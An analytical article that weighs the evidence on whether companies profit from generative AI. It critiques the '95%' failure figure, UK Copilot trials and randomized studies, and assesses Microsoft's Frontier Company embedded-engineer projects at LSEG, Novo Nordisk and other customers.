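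In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the share prices of companies whose employees did a lot of work that AI could affect rose about 5% relative to those of other companies, according to Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues. Investors were anticipating future profits, however, since two weeks was far too soon for AI to have produced any.

The studies that measure output directly find that AI can produce gains in a particular job, while those that look at whole firms find small effects or none. These results are compatible because a support center may employ only a few percent of a company's staff, and a 15% gain among 3% of the workforce is less than half a percent for the company.

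Microsoft's premise is therefore true only in a limited sense. Most companies that use AI can't point to an effect on their profit, but the evidence doesn't show that most have lost money on it. There is also little evidence about companies that have spent heavily on AI, whose complaint Frontier Company is supposed to address.

### The "95%" figure

The best-known number in this debate is much gloomier. In July 2025, Challapally, Pease and colleagues wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" on generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. They worked with NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops ways for AI agents to work together.

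They interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They found that 60% of organizations had evaluated AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use, with all other organizations making up the 95%.

But 80% of the organizations had not piloted such a tool, so they don't count as failures. Of the 20% that had, a quarter succeeded. That rate would still be disappointing, but it is much higher than one in twenty. The sample is also very small. If the percentages cover all 52 organizations in the interviews, about ten ran a pilot and two or three succeeded, so one more success would have raised the rate noticeably.

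The 95% figure also leaves out the tools most companies had bought. For general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Copilot, the same chart shows 50% of organizations running pilots and 40% reaching successful use. Challapally and colleagues argue that these tools mainly help individuals and do little to raise profits. They may be right, but the 95% figure still doesn't cover all spending on generative AI.

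The definition of success changes within the text. Beside the chart, a tool is successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable indicators of performance. The summary refers to pilots "extracting millions in value." A tool that saved a department $200,000 a year could meet the first two definitions but not the third. None of the definitions requires calculating a return, and a tool with no measurable profit yet doesn't necessarily have a return of zero.

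Challapally and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They call the figures "directionally accurate", warn that the organizations willing to talk to them may be unusual, and say that six months may be too short to judge a complicated system. The headline figure spread without these warnings. Estrada (2025), one of the first to cover the findings, described the 5% as pilots that achieved rapid revenue growth, which is narrower than any of the definitions above. Estrada also referred to 150 interviews instead of 52. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that stock-market investors had treated the findings as a verdict on AI as a whole.

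Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) reports that Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, called on the project to publish its full data or retract the paper. That seems fair. The interviews may still show what was frustrating managers in early 2025, but the 95% is not a reliable failure rate for AI projects, and certainly not for those that began in late 2026 with much better models.

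### How the British government measured Copilot

The positive figures have problems too. The figure of 43 minutes a day comes from NHS England's trial of Copilot with 30,000 workers. Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) describes the trial as the largest of its kind in healthcare. In the UK government press release, the head of Microsoft's British business referred more carefully to "a reported 43 minutes every day".

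The 43-minute figure comes from 86 case studies nominated by the participating organizations, not from the 30,000 workers, according to Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*. That article draws on a freedom of information disclosure reported by the magazine Private Eye. Staff estimated their own savings, and nobody timed them. An organization asked for a case study is likely to choose someone who finds Copilot useful. The same document contains estimates of 33 minutes a day and four hours a month, or about 12 minutes a working day, but the government publicized the highest estimate.

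The Department for Business and Trade tried harder to find out what Copilot changed. It gave out 1,000 licences from October to December 2024, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) describes how the department asked everyone with a licence to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department could use 300 diaries, about a third of what it had hoped for.

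They then made two corrections, counting time spent with Copilot as a loss if the person did not use the output or would never have done the task without Copilot. For example, an employee who takes half an hour to make an illustration that would have taken two hours by hand appears to save an hour and a half, but has wasted half an hour if nobody needed the illustration. With both corrections, the average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6 hours, and making images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5 hours.

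The corrections reduce the total saving from about 55 minutes per person per working day to about 25, calculated by multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of times it appears in the diaries. The second figure may be too low, since some of the new tasks were presumably worth doing. But the difference shows that an evaluator can more than double the estimated time saved by counting work that nobody used or needed.

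The department also observed 11 employees doing the same short tasks, six with Copilot and five without it. An assessor who didn't know which group each person was in scored the results out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
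| Analyzing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |

With so few people, one slow or careless employee could change any of these results. The slides still illustrate why saved time is not the same as output. Employees with Copilot finished almost eight minutes sooner, but somebody would have had to correct their work.

The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. Critics of Copilot often repeat this finding, but the evaluators say that productivity was not a key aim of their study and that they collected little data on it. They interviewed only six colleagues without Copilot. Some employees said they used the saved time for more important work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk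 at lunchtime.

About 30% of licence holders used Copilot on an average working day, and about 64% used it at least once a week. If a department pays for every licence, the gains from the people who use Copilot also have to cover the cost of the idle licences.

Other parts of the government measured Copilot's time savings in different ways and got different results. The Government Digital Service's *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report* (2025), which drew on a user survey and focus groups, said that more than 20,000 civil servants saved an average of 26 minutes a day by their own estimates. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and compared them statistically with 2,535 colleagues who didn't have it, though both groups were describing their own work. HMRC, the tax authority, randomly assigned its staff to groups and found a saving of about 12 minutes a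 day, according to Office Watch. Random assignment matters because volunteers tend to expect to like the product.

| Source of the estimate | Method | Minutes saved a day | Value a year at $40 an hour | Share that must become useful output to cover a $360 seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England | 86 nominated case studies | 43 | $6,300 | 5.7% |
| Government Digital Service | Users' own estimates | 26 | $3,800 | 9.4% |
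| Department for Business and Trade | Diaries, after corrections | About 25 | $3,700 | 9.8% |
| HMRC | Randomly chosen groups | 12 | $1,800 | 20.5% |

Copilot could be worth buying even if it saves only 12 minutes a day. The NHS deal is worth roughly £120 million, according to The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, or about £240 per person. If an hour of staff time costs the health service £20, Copilot has to save 12 useful hours per person over the life of the contract to cover its price. Saving 12 minutes a day would add up to 44 hours a year. NHS England may therefore have made a reasonable purchase, even though the 43-minute figure is poor evidence for it. To find out, it would have to measure whether staff see more patients or whether it spends less on temporary workers, not how much time staff think they save.

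These trials also tested an earlier version of Copilot. Most took place in late 2024 or early 2025, when Copilot mainly drafted and summarized text, so they provide little evidence about the agents that Frontier Company builds.

### Who gains from a gloomy or a cheerful answer

Almost everyone who publishes a figure on AI's returns has something to sell. According to Office Watch, Accenture wrote the NHS evaluation and also sells Copilot installations to the British government. Office Watch itself sells books about using AI well and has criticized Microsoft's marketing for years, so it has its own reasons to favor a low figure.

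Consultancies benefit most if only some companies earn a good return on AI, since few would need advice if all of them did and few would want to try if none did. Two of the people who wrote up McKinsey's survey lead QuantumBlack, its AI business. They report that a few companies do very well, most don't, and the successful ones have habits others could copy. This may well be true, but it also advertises McKinsey's services. Deloitte likewise writes in *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) that "the greatest gains still lie ahead". Its survey covered more than 3,200 leaders directly involved in their companies' AI projects, who have their own reasons to think those projects are going well.

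Challapally and colleagues had a gloomier headline but a similar remedy. They advise companies to buy systems that learn from use instead of building their own, and they name NANDA's technology as part of the solution. They report that tools from outside partnerships reached full use about twice as often as tools that companies built themselves. Suppliers of AI engineers could use that finding to sell their services, although Challapally and colleagues warn that the companies that chose partners may have differed in other ways.

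The five biggest builders of data centers were on track to spend more than $650 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026). The article argues that only gains across the companies that buy their services could justify that spending.

Microsoft has an interest in both answers, because it sells Copilot partly on the time that employees save, and Frontier Company on the complaint that companies can't turn AI into profit. Both claims can be true, since saving employees time may not increase profit. But a customer that bought Copilot to save time might reasonably ask why it should also pay for engineers.

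The figures from the economists who worked with central banks are probably the best available for the average company, because these economists have the least commercial interest in the results and publish their questions and methods. But the figures still depend on executives separating the effect of AI from everything else that happened to their business over three years, and most executives are no better at this than anyone else.

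## Whether poor deployment is what holds returns back

A company that earns little from AI has good reason to hire Frontier Company only if better engineering would raise its returns. Microsoft's executives believe it usually would. Fiona Carney, Microsoft's chief operating officer for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a company event that organizations struggling to see a return "aren't held back by technology". She blamed misalignment between business and IT, between experimentation and execution, and between ambition and accountability, according to Technology Record, a publication that Microsoft supports.

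Others share Carney's view. Waters (2026), in *Microsoft Shifts Its Enterprise AI Strategy from Building Models to Deployment*, cites industry analysts who think companies often find it harder to redesign their processes around a model than to choose one. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) makes a similar argument, comparing AI to steam engines and semiconductors, which produced returns once companies had worked out how to use them widely.

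Carney's diagnosis mixes two problems. A system may fit the work badly because someone chose the wrong task for it or never connected it to the right data, which an engineer can fix. Or managers may disagree about what the system is for and leave everyone's job as it was, which an outside engineer can't change. Carney also leaves out three other possible explanations: the tools may make too many mistakes, they may cost too much to run, or the gains may take years to appear.

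| Explanation for weak returns | What it predicts | How much embedded engineers could help |
|---|---|---|
| Systems fit the work badly | Companies with the same tools get very different results, depending on where they use them | A lot |
| Tools are unreliable | Results improve when a better model arrives, even if nothing else changes | Somewhat, by adding tests and checks |
| Running costs are too high | Companies produce more, but the bills use up the gain | Somewhat, by choosing cheaper models |
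| Organizations do not change how they work | Tasks that one person controls get faster, and shared tasks do not | Only if managers act on their advice |
| Gains take years | Adopters do worse at first and better later | Only if they shorten the wait |

### What changed when workers got Copilot

The best evidence on whether work has to change comes from an experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024 (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*). The firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave a randomly chosen half of them access to Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months. The researchers measured time spent on email, meetings and documents from the software's logs, so they didn't have to rely on workers' memories.

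Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average, including people who had a licence but hardly used it. For workers who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, the estimated cut was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many email conversations as before. They also gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email.

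The average of 1.3 hours a week is about 16 minutes a working day, close to the 12 minutes HMRC found in its randomized trial. Two randomized trials with similar results are more convincing than any of the larger self-reported figures from users.

Workers used Copilot more often in Teams, Microsoft's video-meeting program, than anywhere else, but their time in meetings didn't change significantly. They appeared to finish documents faster, especially those with several contributors, but they didn't take charge of more documents.

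Dillon and colleagues think this is because a worker can change how she handles her inbox without asking anyone, while a shorter weekly meeting needs everyone's agreement. This is consistent with unchanged ways of working holding returns back. In a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), they also raise the possibility that better meeting tools might lead people to hold shorter meetings but more of them, and that the two effects could cancel out. This is less likely because the kinds of meetings people attended barely changed.

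If coordination is the obstacle, teams in which more people have Copilot should change more. The researchers found no significant difference, but the test was weak because too few people on each team had Copilot for the team to reorganize around it. Firms could buy only 300 licences each at the time. The typical participant had one close colleague with Copilot, and even in the better-supplied half of the sample, only 37% of close colleagues had it.

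Firms differed widely in how much they used Copilot. In one firm, workers with access used it in an average of 6% of weeks, and in another they used it in 75%. A worker's firm explained about 26% of the variation in use, more than twice as much as the worker's previous habits. The researchers couldn't see what the firms did differently, but they suggest that training and management may explain the gap. This partly supports Carney, since every firm had the same technology, but it doesn't show whether the firms with low use needed engineers or just better managers.

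Microsoft's newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. For Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), a research firm surveyed 20,000 people who use AI at work. Microsoft attributes 67% of the benefit they reported to their organization's culture, managers and personnel practices, and 32% to their own attitudes and behavior. But the same people rated both their employer and the benefit, so someone who likes their job may have rated both highly. The survey is more useful on incentives, which engineers can't fix. Only 13% said they would be rewarded for reinventing their work with AI if the results fell short, and 45% said it felt safer to concentrate on their current goals.

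McKinsey found in 2025 that the companies gaining most from AI were nearly three times as likely as others to have fundamentally redesigned individual workflows, according to FM magazine's *Transformation-focused companies are outpacing others in AI*. Redesign may well have caused the gains, but a survey can't establish that, because well-run companies are more likely both to redesign their work and to make money from AI.

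### What happens when companies learn where to use AI

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, got around this problem with an experiment on 515 fast-growing startups. All of them received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for using them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship, according to a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

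The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. Every startup had the same models at the same price, so neither can explain the difference. The obstacle was working out where in the business to use the models, which Kim, Kim and Koning call the mapping problem.

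This is the strongest evidence that poor deployment holds returns back, but it offers less support for placing Microsoft's engineers inside businesses. The startups benefited from examples and then built their systems themselves. Microsoft could teach a customer the same lesson in a few workshops, at a small fraction of the cost of a team of engineers.

The revenue figure should also be read with caution, because the biggest gains went to the top tenth of startups, and many of these businesses were tiny. One grew from nothing to $40,000 in revenue during the ten-week program. A startup with five employees can change how everyone works much faster than an insurer with thousands of employees and a 30-year-old claims database. A large company may therefore need engineers to act on what it learns, though the experiment didn't test this.

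### Outside partners and internal builds

Challapally and colleagues found in their interviews that tools from outside partnerships reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that organizations built themselves. Employees also used the outside tools nearly twice as much. These findings favor suppliers of AI engineers, but they come from the researchers whose figure of 95% of organizations getting no return proved so unreliable.

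In the project's own figures, only a quarter of the organizations that piloted a specialized tool put it into successful use. If every deployment had been a success, that share would have to be between 33% and 67%. Many tools must therefore have gone into use without producing the lasting effect that counted as success elsewhere in the same research.

The companies that hired partners may also have been different to begin with. A company that pays a supplier usually has a budget, a senior manager who wants the project and a fairly clear idea of what it is buying. Internal builds include projects like these, but also informal experiments started by a couple of programmers. Suppliers also choose their customers, and a sensible supplier avoids companies with messy data. Challapally and colleagues mention differences in risk appetite, purchasing skill and technical ability.

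Partners could appear to double the chance of deployment without having any effect on it, if their projects were better prepared. Suppose well-prepared projects reach deployment 80% of the time and badly prepared ones 20%, no matter who builds them. If 78% of partnership projects but only 22% of internal ones were well prepared, deployment rates would be 67% and 33%. The true effect of partnering is probably larger than zero, but these interviews can't measure it.

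French data point the other way. Calvino and Fontanelli found that companies using AI are more productive mainly because productive companies are more likely to adopt it, according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). This did not seem to be the main reason for the advantage among companies that develop AI in-house. That fits poorly with the idea that internal builds usually fail, but it doesn't show that an ordinary company should start building, since companies that can do so tend to have unusual staff.

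Neither comparison quite matches what Frontier Company offers. Its engineers are supposed to build systems with the customer's staff, and Challapally and colleagues had too few joint projects to give a rate for them. They report that tools requiring extensive customization often stalled at the pilot stage, especially where a company's internal logic was complicated, yet they advise buyers to demand deep customization. Customization may be valuable but hard to do well, which would be a good argument for experienced engineers. Or perhaps companies should start with simpler tools.

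Microsoft could settle much of this question. If more customers want a team than it can supply, it could choose at random which get one first, then compare their results with those of the customers still waiting.

### Unreliable tools and high running costs

Carney's claim that technology isn't the obstacle goes too far. When Challapally and colleagues asked people what stopped AI tools from spreading, concerns about output quality came second, behind unwillingness to adopt new tools. In the invented insurer's claims department, checking the agent's work accounts for $6 of the $9.10 cost of settling a claim. An agent that handlers could trust without checking would save the insurer more than all other possible improvements combined.

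But people sometimes blame the model for problems that have other causes. Challapally and colleagues interviewed a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a specialized contract analysis tool. She kept going back to ChatGPT because she could guide it until she got what she needed, although the supplier said its tool used the same underlying technology. If that was true, the problem was poor deployment by outside specialists, who had made a good model less useful.

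If reliability were the main obstacle, results should improve sharply when better models come out. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for this improvement at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. The study measures output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. Its data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, during which three new generations of a leading model came out.

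The company came close to its goal in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing as the developer used it more. The researchers could not separate the effects of the three model generations. After allowing for anything that affected all developers in the same month, including a better model, they still estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. So practice seems to account for a good part of the gain. Better models may account for much of the rest, since the share of changes written by AI rose fastest after one of the releases. The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

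This company set no limits on how much AI its developers used, so cost can't explain why it needed ten months. In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, about 20% of respondents said that operating costs had constrained their organization's use of AI, and most expected their organization to spend more. The problem will probably grow as suppliers charge for usage, but it affects too few companies to explain why most see no effect on profit.

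Running costs matter most for cheap tasks. If the insurer's computing bill tripled, settling a claim would cost $12.30, still about half the original $24. But an agent that uses $2 of computing to answer a question loses money if an employee earning $40 an hour could answer it in two minutes, for $1.33. Good engineers can help by noticing when a task doesn't need an agent.

### The productivity J-curve

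Even a well-chosen, reliable and affordable system may look like a failure for a year or two. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why. A major new technology requires a lot of spending on things like new procedures and training. This spending is an investment because it pays off later, but the statistics mostly don't count it as one. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, when the spending is recorded as a cost with no matching output. It rises too fast later, when the benefits are recorded without the investment that produced them. On a chart, the dip and rise look like the letter J.

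Suppose a hypothetical firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. In the first year of an AI project, ten of them stop producing goods to clean up records and work out new procedures. In the second year, five are still doing this, while the other 95 each produce 6% more than before the project. By the third year, all 100 are producing goods again, each 12% more than before. In the table, the cost of the reorganization is the value of the goods the reassigned employees could otherwise have produced.

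| Year | Goods produced | Measured output per employee | Unrecorded investment | Output per employee including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.00 million | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9.00 million | $90,000 | $1.00 million | $100,000 |
| 2 | $10.07 million | $100,700 | $0.53 million | $106,000 |
| 3 | $11.20 million | $112,000 | $0 | $112,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 24% in two years. When the investment is included, productivity rises by 12% without ever falling. Excluding the cost of the AI itself, the firm is $930,000 behind after two years and $270,000 ahead after three. A finance chief who judged the project after one year would probably cancel it.

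The effect can be large for a whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that US productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% higher than the official figure if it counted the hidden investment connected with computers and software.

Some of the dip may be a real loss, though. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, studied tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. Greater use of AI was initially associated with lower productivity. The researchers conclude that measurement error can't fully explain this, because factories also built up stocks of half-finished goods and cut jobs. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

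Early adopters later grew faster on average, but that average covers only businesses that survived the dip, which makes the recovery look better than it was. The data also mostly predate chatbots. A factory that installs AI to inspect its products has more to rearrange than an office that buys Copilot, so today's dips may be shorter. The software company's ten months fit a delay of this kind, as does the growing use of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that firms that had adopted it by June 2025 used it roughly four times as much by March 2026. However, more use doesn't necessarily mean more profit, and OpenAI employed or paid all the researchers.

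Companies can use the J-curve to excuse almost any poor return, because a project that will pay off and one that never will can look the same in the first year's accounts. Direct measures of performance are more informative. If the insurer's agent makes fewer mistakes each month, the insurer has some reason to wait for the profit, but if the error rate hasn't fallen in six months, it probably shouldn't keep waiting.

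The J-curve also makes it hard to judge how much embedded engineers help. Companies are most likely to ask for help when they are disappointed, which may be near the bottom of the dip. If profits then recover, the engineers will get the credit, even if the recovery would have come without them.

Poor fit and unchanged ways of working seem to be the biggest obstacles to returns, with delay making both look worse. Reliability still matters, mostly because people have to check what AI produces. Microsoft is right about much of the problem, but its engineers can directly solve only part of it.

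### Whether better AI will replace the engineers

AI agents now finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests by April 2026. If an agent can connect a database, write the tests and correct its own mistakes, a customer may soon have little reason to bring in a supplier's programmers.

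Estrada and Herrera reported a comparison by Shan Sinha that can support this view, although he meant it as praise. He likened these engineers to the people who built company websites in the dot-com boom. Simple tools later let small businesses make their own websites, and many large companies hired their own web teams. Something similar may already be happening with AI. In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32% said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. Lieven Van der Veken, a senior partner at McKinsey, says leaders used to assume that AI was beyond their own technology teams but now ask what they need to build AI tools themselves, though he doesn't think they should give up on outside partners.

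The argument that companies will keep needing embedded engineers starts with the parts of the job that aren't programming. Microsoft advises companies to give every agent an identity and a set of permissions, and to decide who reviews its work and who may change the process it follows. An agent can draft a request for access to the insurer's payment records, but a person responsible for those records has to approve it. Claims handlers also have to explain how they spot a bad repair estimate. They may not want to if they think the agent will take their jobs, and a more capable model doesn't make it much easier to persuade them.

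Faster programming can also move the bottleneck elsewhere. He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled and that human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, so quality didn't visibly suffer. But the gains were barely present in the company's old code, and big insurers and banks have a lot of old code. Future models may handle old code better, so it is a weaker reason to expect a lasting need for embedded engineers than the question of who has the authority to approve things.

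Suppose programming makes up 60% of the cost of the insurer's $600,000 system, and agents reduce that part by 90%. The system would then cost $276,000, and even free programming couldn't bring it below $240,000, the cost of everything else. Cheaper projects could also bring in customers who can't afford one today, so Frontier Company might still have plenty of work even if each project needed fewer people.

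However, much of the remaining human work belongs to the customer. A Microsoft engineer has no more authority than an agent to open the insurer's payment records or change a claims handler's job. An outsider can still help by showing what worked at another insurer, or by getting two departments that distrust each other to agree. This is closer to what Althoff's industry specialists do than to programming. The unit seems likely to outlast the shortage of programmers only if those specialists are as good as he says, in which case it will compete more directly with consultancies than with OpenAI.

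## What embedded engineers have delivered so far

In the year before it launched Frontier Company, Microsoft tested the approach by completing more than 330 projects for 164 customers, or about two each. Nadella gave investors these totals on July 29, 2026, and did not update them on the October earnings call. The totals don't measure whether customers benefited. Nadella did not say how many of the systems are in use, what the projects cost, how much they earned or saved, or how many Microsoft abandoned.

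He also did not define a project, so it could be a system that thousands of people use every day or a prototype built in two weeks. The testing lasted about a year, so most of the systems were less than a year old in July, too new for anyone to know how well they would last.

An average of two projects per customer could mean that most customers came back for a second, or that 130 had one project each and the other 34 had about six. The first would be good news, since a customer that pays for more work has presumably found the first project useful. Microsoft could clear this up by publishing the share of customers that paid full price for a second project.

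Leaving out abandoned projects can also make the results look better than they were. Suppose Microsoft started 450 projects, abandoned 120, and completed the other 330, which cut costs by an average of 20%. If the abandoned projects saved nothing, the average for all 450 would be less than 15%.

Microsoft's publicity for its embedded engineers features about ten customers, at most about 6% of the 164, and Microsoft chose them. Choosing the best cases can make even useless work look good. Suppose the projects had no effect, but customers' costs changed for other reasons, by less than 10% in either direction for about two-thirds of them (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10%). Costs would still have fallen by about 20% on average for the ten luckiest of the 164. The real projects probably had some effect, but success stories can't show how large it was for a typical customer.

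### The London Stock Exchange Group's search tool

The individual cases still show what the engineers build. Finance professionals use Workspace, a program from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), to look up prices, company accounts, news and analysts' forecasts. LSEG and Microsoft's engineers built AI Search, which lets Workspace users ask for this information in plain English.

In a guide for users, LSEG (2026) gives a sample question that asks which semiconductor companies have the highest forecast earnings growth and what their managers said about demand for AI chips. Answering it takes several steps:

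1. The system splits the question into parts and works out where to look for each.
2. It gets the earnings forecasts from a database, using only data that the user's licence covers.
3. It searches transcripts of the companies' earnings calls for passages about AI chips.
4. An AI model from OpenAI or Anthropic writes an answer from this material and adds a link to the source of each figure or statement. If the source is a document, the user can click to see the exact passage.

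Developers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. It makes the model less likely to invent an answer, because the model works from documents it has just received as well as what it learned in training.

AI Search reaches the data through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools. Without such a standard, every AI application would need its own custom connection to financial data, according to LSEG's *Trusted Financial Data for AI*.

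In July, AI Search offered end-of-day prices but not live ones, and it could not handle questions about exact dates. LSEG capped each user's monthly use, counting complicated questions more heavily than simple ones, and advised users to check critical figures against the source.

The links make that easy, but they only help users check what is in the answer. If the search misses a semiconductor company that belongs at the top of the list, the answer will be wrong even if every link in it is correct, and analysts who rely on it might never notice.

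LSEG would need to test for mistakes like this, but its guide gives no error rate. LSEG's *Act with the same confidence at a new speed*, which announced the tool, promises faster analysis without saying how much time users save. LSEG could measure both by giving analysts 200 questions with known answers. Analysts would answer a random half with AI Search and the rest with their old tools, and LSEG would compare their times and mistakes.

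Microsoft says LSEG improves the tool using customer feedback and live testing, according to Fierce Network's *Microsoft launches Frontier Company with $2.5B for scaling enterprise AI transformation*. Users can mark an answer as unhelpful and choose reasons from a list. Engineers can use this feedback to improve the tool, but users can't report an omission they haven't noticed.

LSEG has also moved 1,200 datasets from 30 older systems into Fabric, Microsoft's data platform, according to TechDefused's *Microsoft outlines Frontier Transformation framework to scale agentic AI*. That work probably made the data easier to search, so the embedded engineers would deserve only part of the credit if AI Search turns out to be excellent.

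### Novo Nordisk's clinical data agent

The drugmaker Novo Nordisk wanted to let its researchers test ideas against data from past clinical trials without waiting weeks for scarce specialists. It had already combined the data in a collection called FounData, which contains more than 200,000 patient-years of observations. Following 100 patients for two years produces 200 patient-years.

Healthcare Digital's *Microsoft & Novo Nordisk* describes how the agent works. A researcher types a question, such as whether a drug worked less well in patients with kidney disease. The agent finds the relevant data, writes and runs code to analyze it statistically, and explains the result. It can also point out confounding factors, for example that the patients with kidney disease were older than the others.

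A mistake in this work could lead Novo Nordisk to spend years on the wrong drug, so the company limits what the agent may do. Rasmus Andersen, who works on the agent there, says it "drafts the analysis; the scientist decides what to do with it." Novo Nordisk and Microsoft ran thousands of automated tests on the agent before putting it into service. Biostatisticians and other experts check its results before the company uses them in a major decision.

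Sid Prabhu, who heads the FounData AI team, says the company could previously pursue perhaps five to ten strong ideas a quarter and can now evaluate more than 50. This is probably the best evidence so far that Microsoft's embedded engineers have made a difference, but pursuing an idea may take much more work than evaluating one. Prabhu's figures are also estimates of capacity, not counts of ideas tested, and he leads the team responsible for the agent.

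The agent's time savings are less clear. Healthcare Digital reports that it has cut the time to get an answer from weeks to minutes. In his review of fiscal 2026 for Microsoft, Althoff wrote only that Novo Nordisk "expects" this improvement, and only for exploratory analyses. His version is safer to rely on, since Microsoft would have good reason to report the saving as a fact if Novo Nordisk had confirmed it.

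The minutes also don't seem to include the experts' checks. If an expert spends one day on each idea, checking 50 ideas a quarter takes 50 working days, compared with five to ten before. That would take up most of one specialist's time at Novo Nordisk, so a shortage of specialists could still delay the work.

Testing more ideas also produces more false leads. Researchers often accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. If they test ten worthless ideas by this standard, the chance that at least one appears to work is about 40%. With 50 worthless ideas, it is about 92%, and on average two or three would appear to work. Novo Nordisk's statisticians know how to correct for this, but the correction also makes it harder for good ideas to pass. A better measure of the agent's value would be how many of the ideas it supports hold up in new trials,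 but those results will take years.

Microsoft's engineers also had a head start that few other customers could give them. Computer Weekly reports that Novo Nordisk was describing FounData to investors in 2024, before Microsoft's year of testing began, so the engineers could work with data that someone else had already cleaned and combined. An insurer with 30 years of untidy claims records would be unlikely to see a similar improvement as quickly.

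The project also did not make Microsoft Novo Nordisk's main AI supplier. On August 10, less than six weeks after Frontier Company launched, Novo Nordisk named AWS its preferred cloud provider and strategic AI partner, according to *Novo Nordisk announces strategic partnership with AWS* (Buntz, 2026). AWS will send its own forward-deployed engineers to work with Novo Nordisk's researchers in London.

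The AWS deal casts some doubt on Lane Shelton's theory that Microsoft will recover the cost of its engineers from later cloud revenue, because a customer can be happy with the engineers and still give much of its future business to another provider. The deal doesn't show that the Microsoft project failed. Novo Nordisk was already using AWS widely, and Healthcare Digital reports that the company is extending the Microsoft agent to trial design and to decisions about which drugs to develop.

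The number of suppliers also makes it hard to tell who deserves credit for any improvement. Novo Nordisk announced a partnership with OpenAI in April, and Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* reports that Claude cut the time to create patient documents from months to minutes. If Novo Nordisk develops drugs faster over the next few years, at least four AI suppliers could claim to have helped.

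### "Measurable outcomes" without measurements

Fierce Network reports that Microsoft said at the launch that its customers Novo Nordisk, Land O'Lakes and Unilever were seeing measurable outcomes. Prabhu gave an estimate for Novo Nordisk, but Microsoft gave no figures for Land O'Lakes or Unilever on its July and October earnings calls, in Althoff's review of the year or on the unit's web page.

Land O'Lakes, the agricultural cooperative, has an AI assistant called Oz. In January, Microsoft (2026) presented it as a way to bring AI to farming at a time of rising costs and shrinking margins. TechDefused reports that Oz turns an 800-page crop protection guide into practical guidance. Oz must be quicker to consult than 800 pages, but its value depends on whether farmers lose less of their crop or spend less on protecting it. Land O'Lakes could check this by comparing farms whose advisers use Oz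 with similar farms whose advisers don't.

On the October call, Nadella described a Unilever system that takes orders and handles coupons and disputes without human involvement. Microsoft calls it "touchless". Unilever has since added a Microsoft model trained on records of the system's work, as Nadella advises other companies to do. But he gave no error rate or savings, and he didn't say whether embedded engineers had built the system or whether it was the work Microsoft had cited in July. The system can still settle disputes wrongly, and with nobody involved, those mistakes might take longer to notice.

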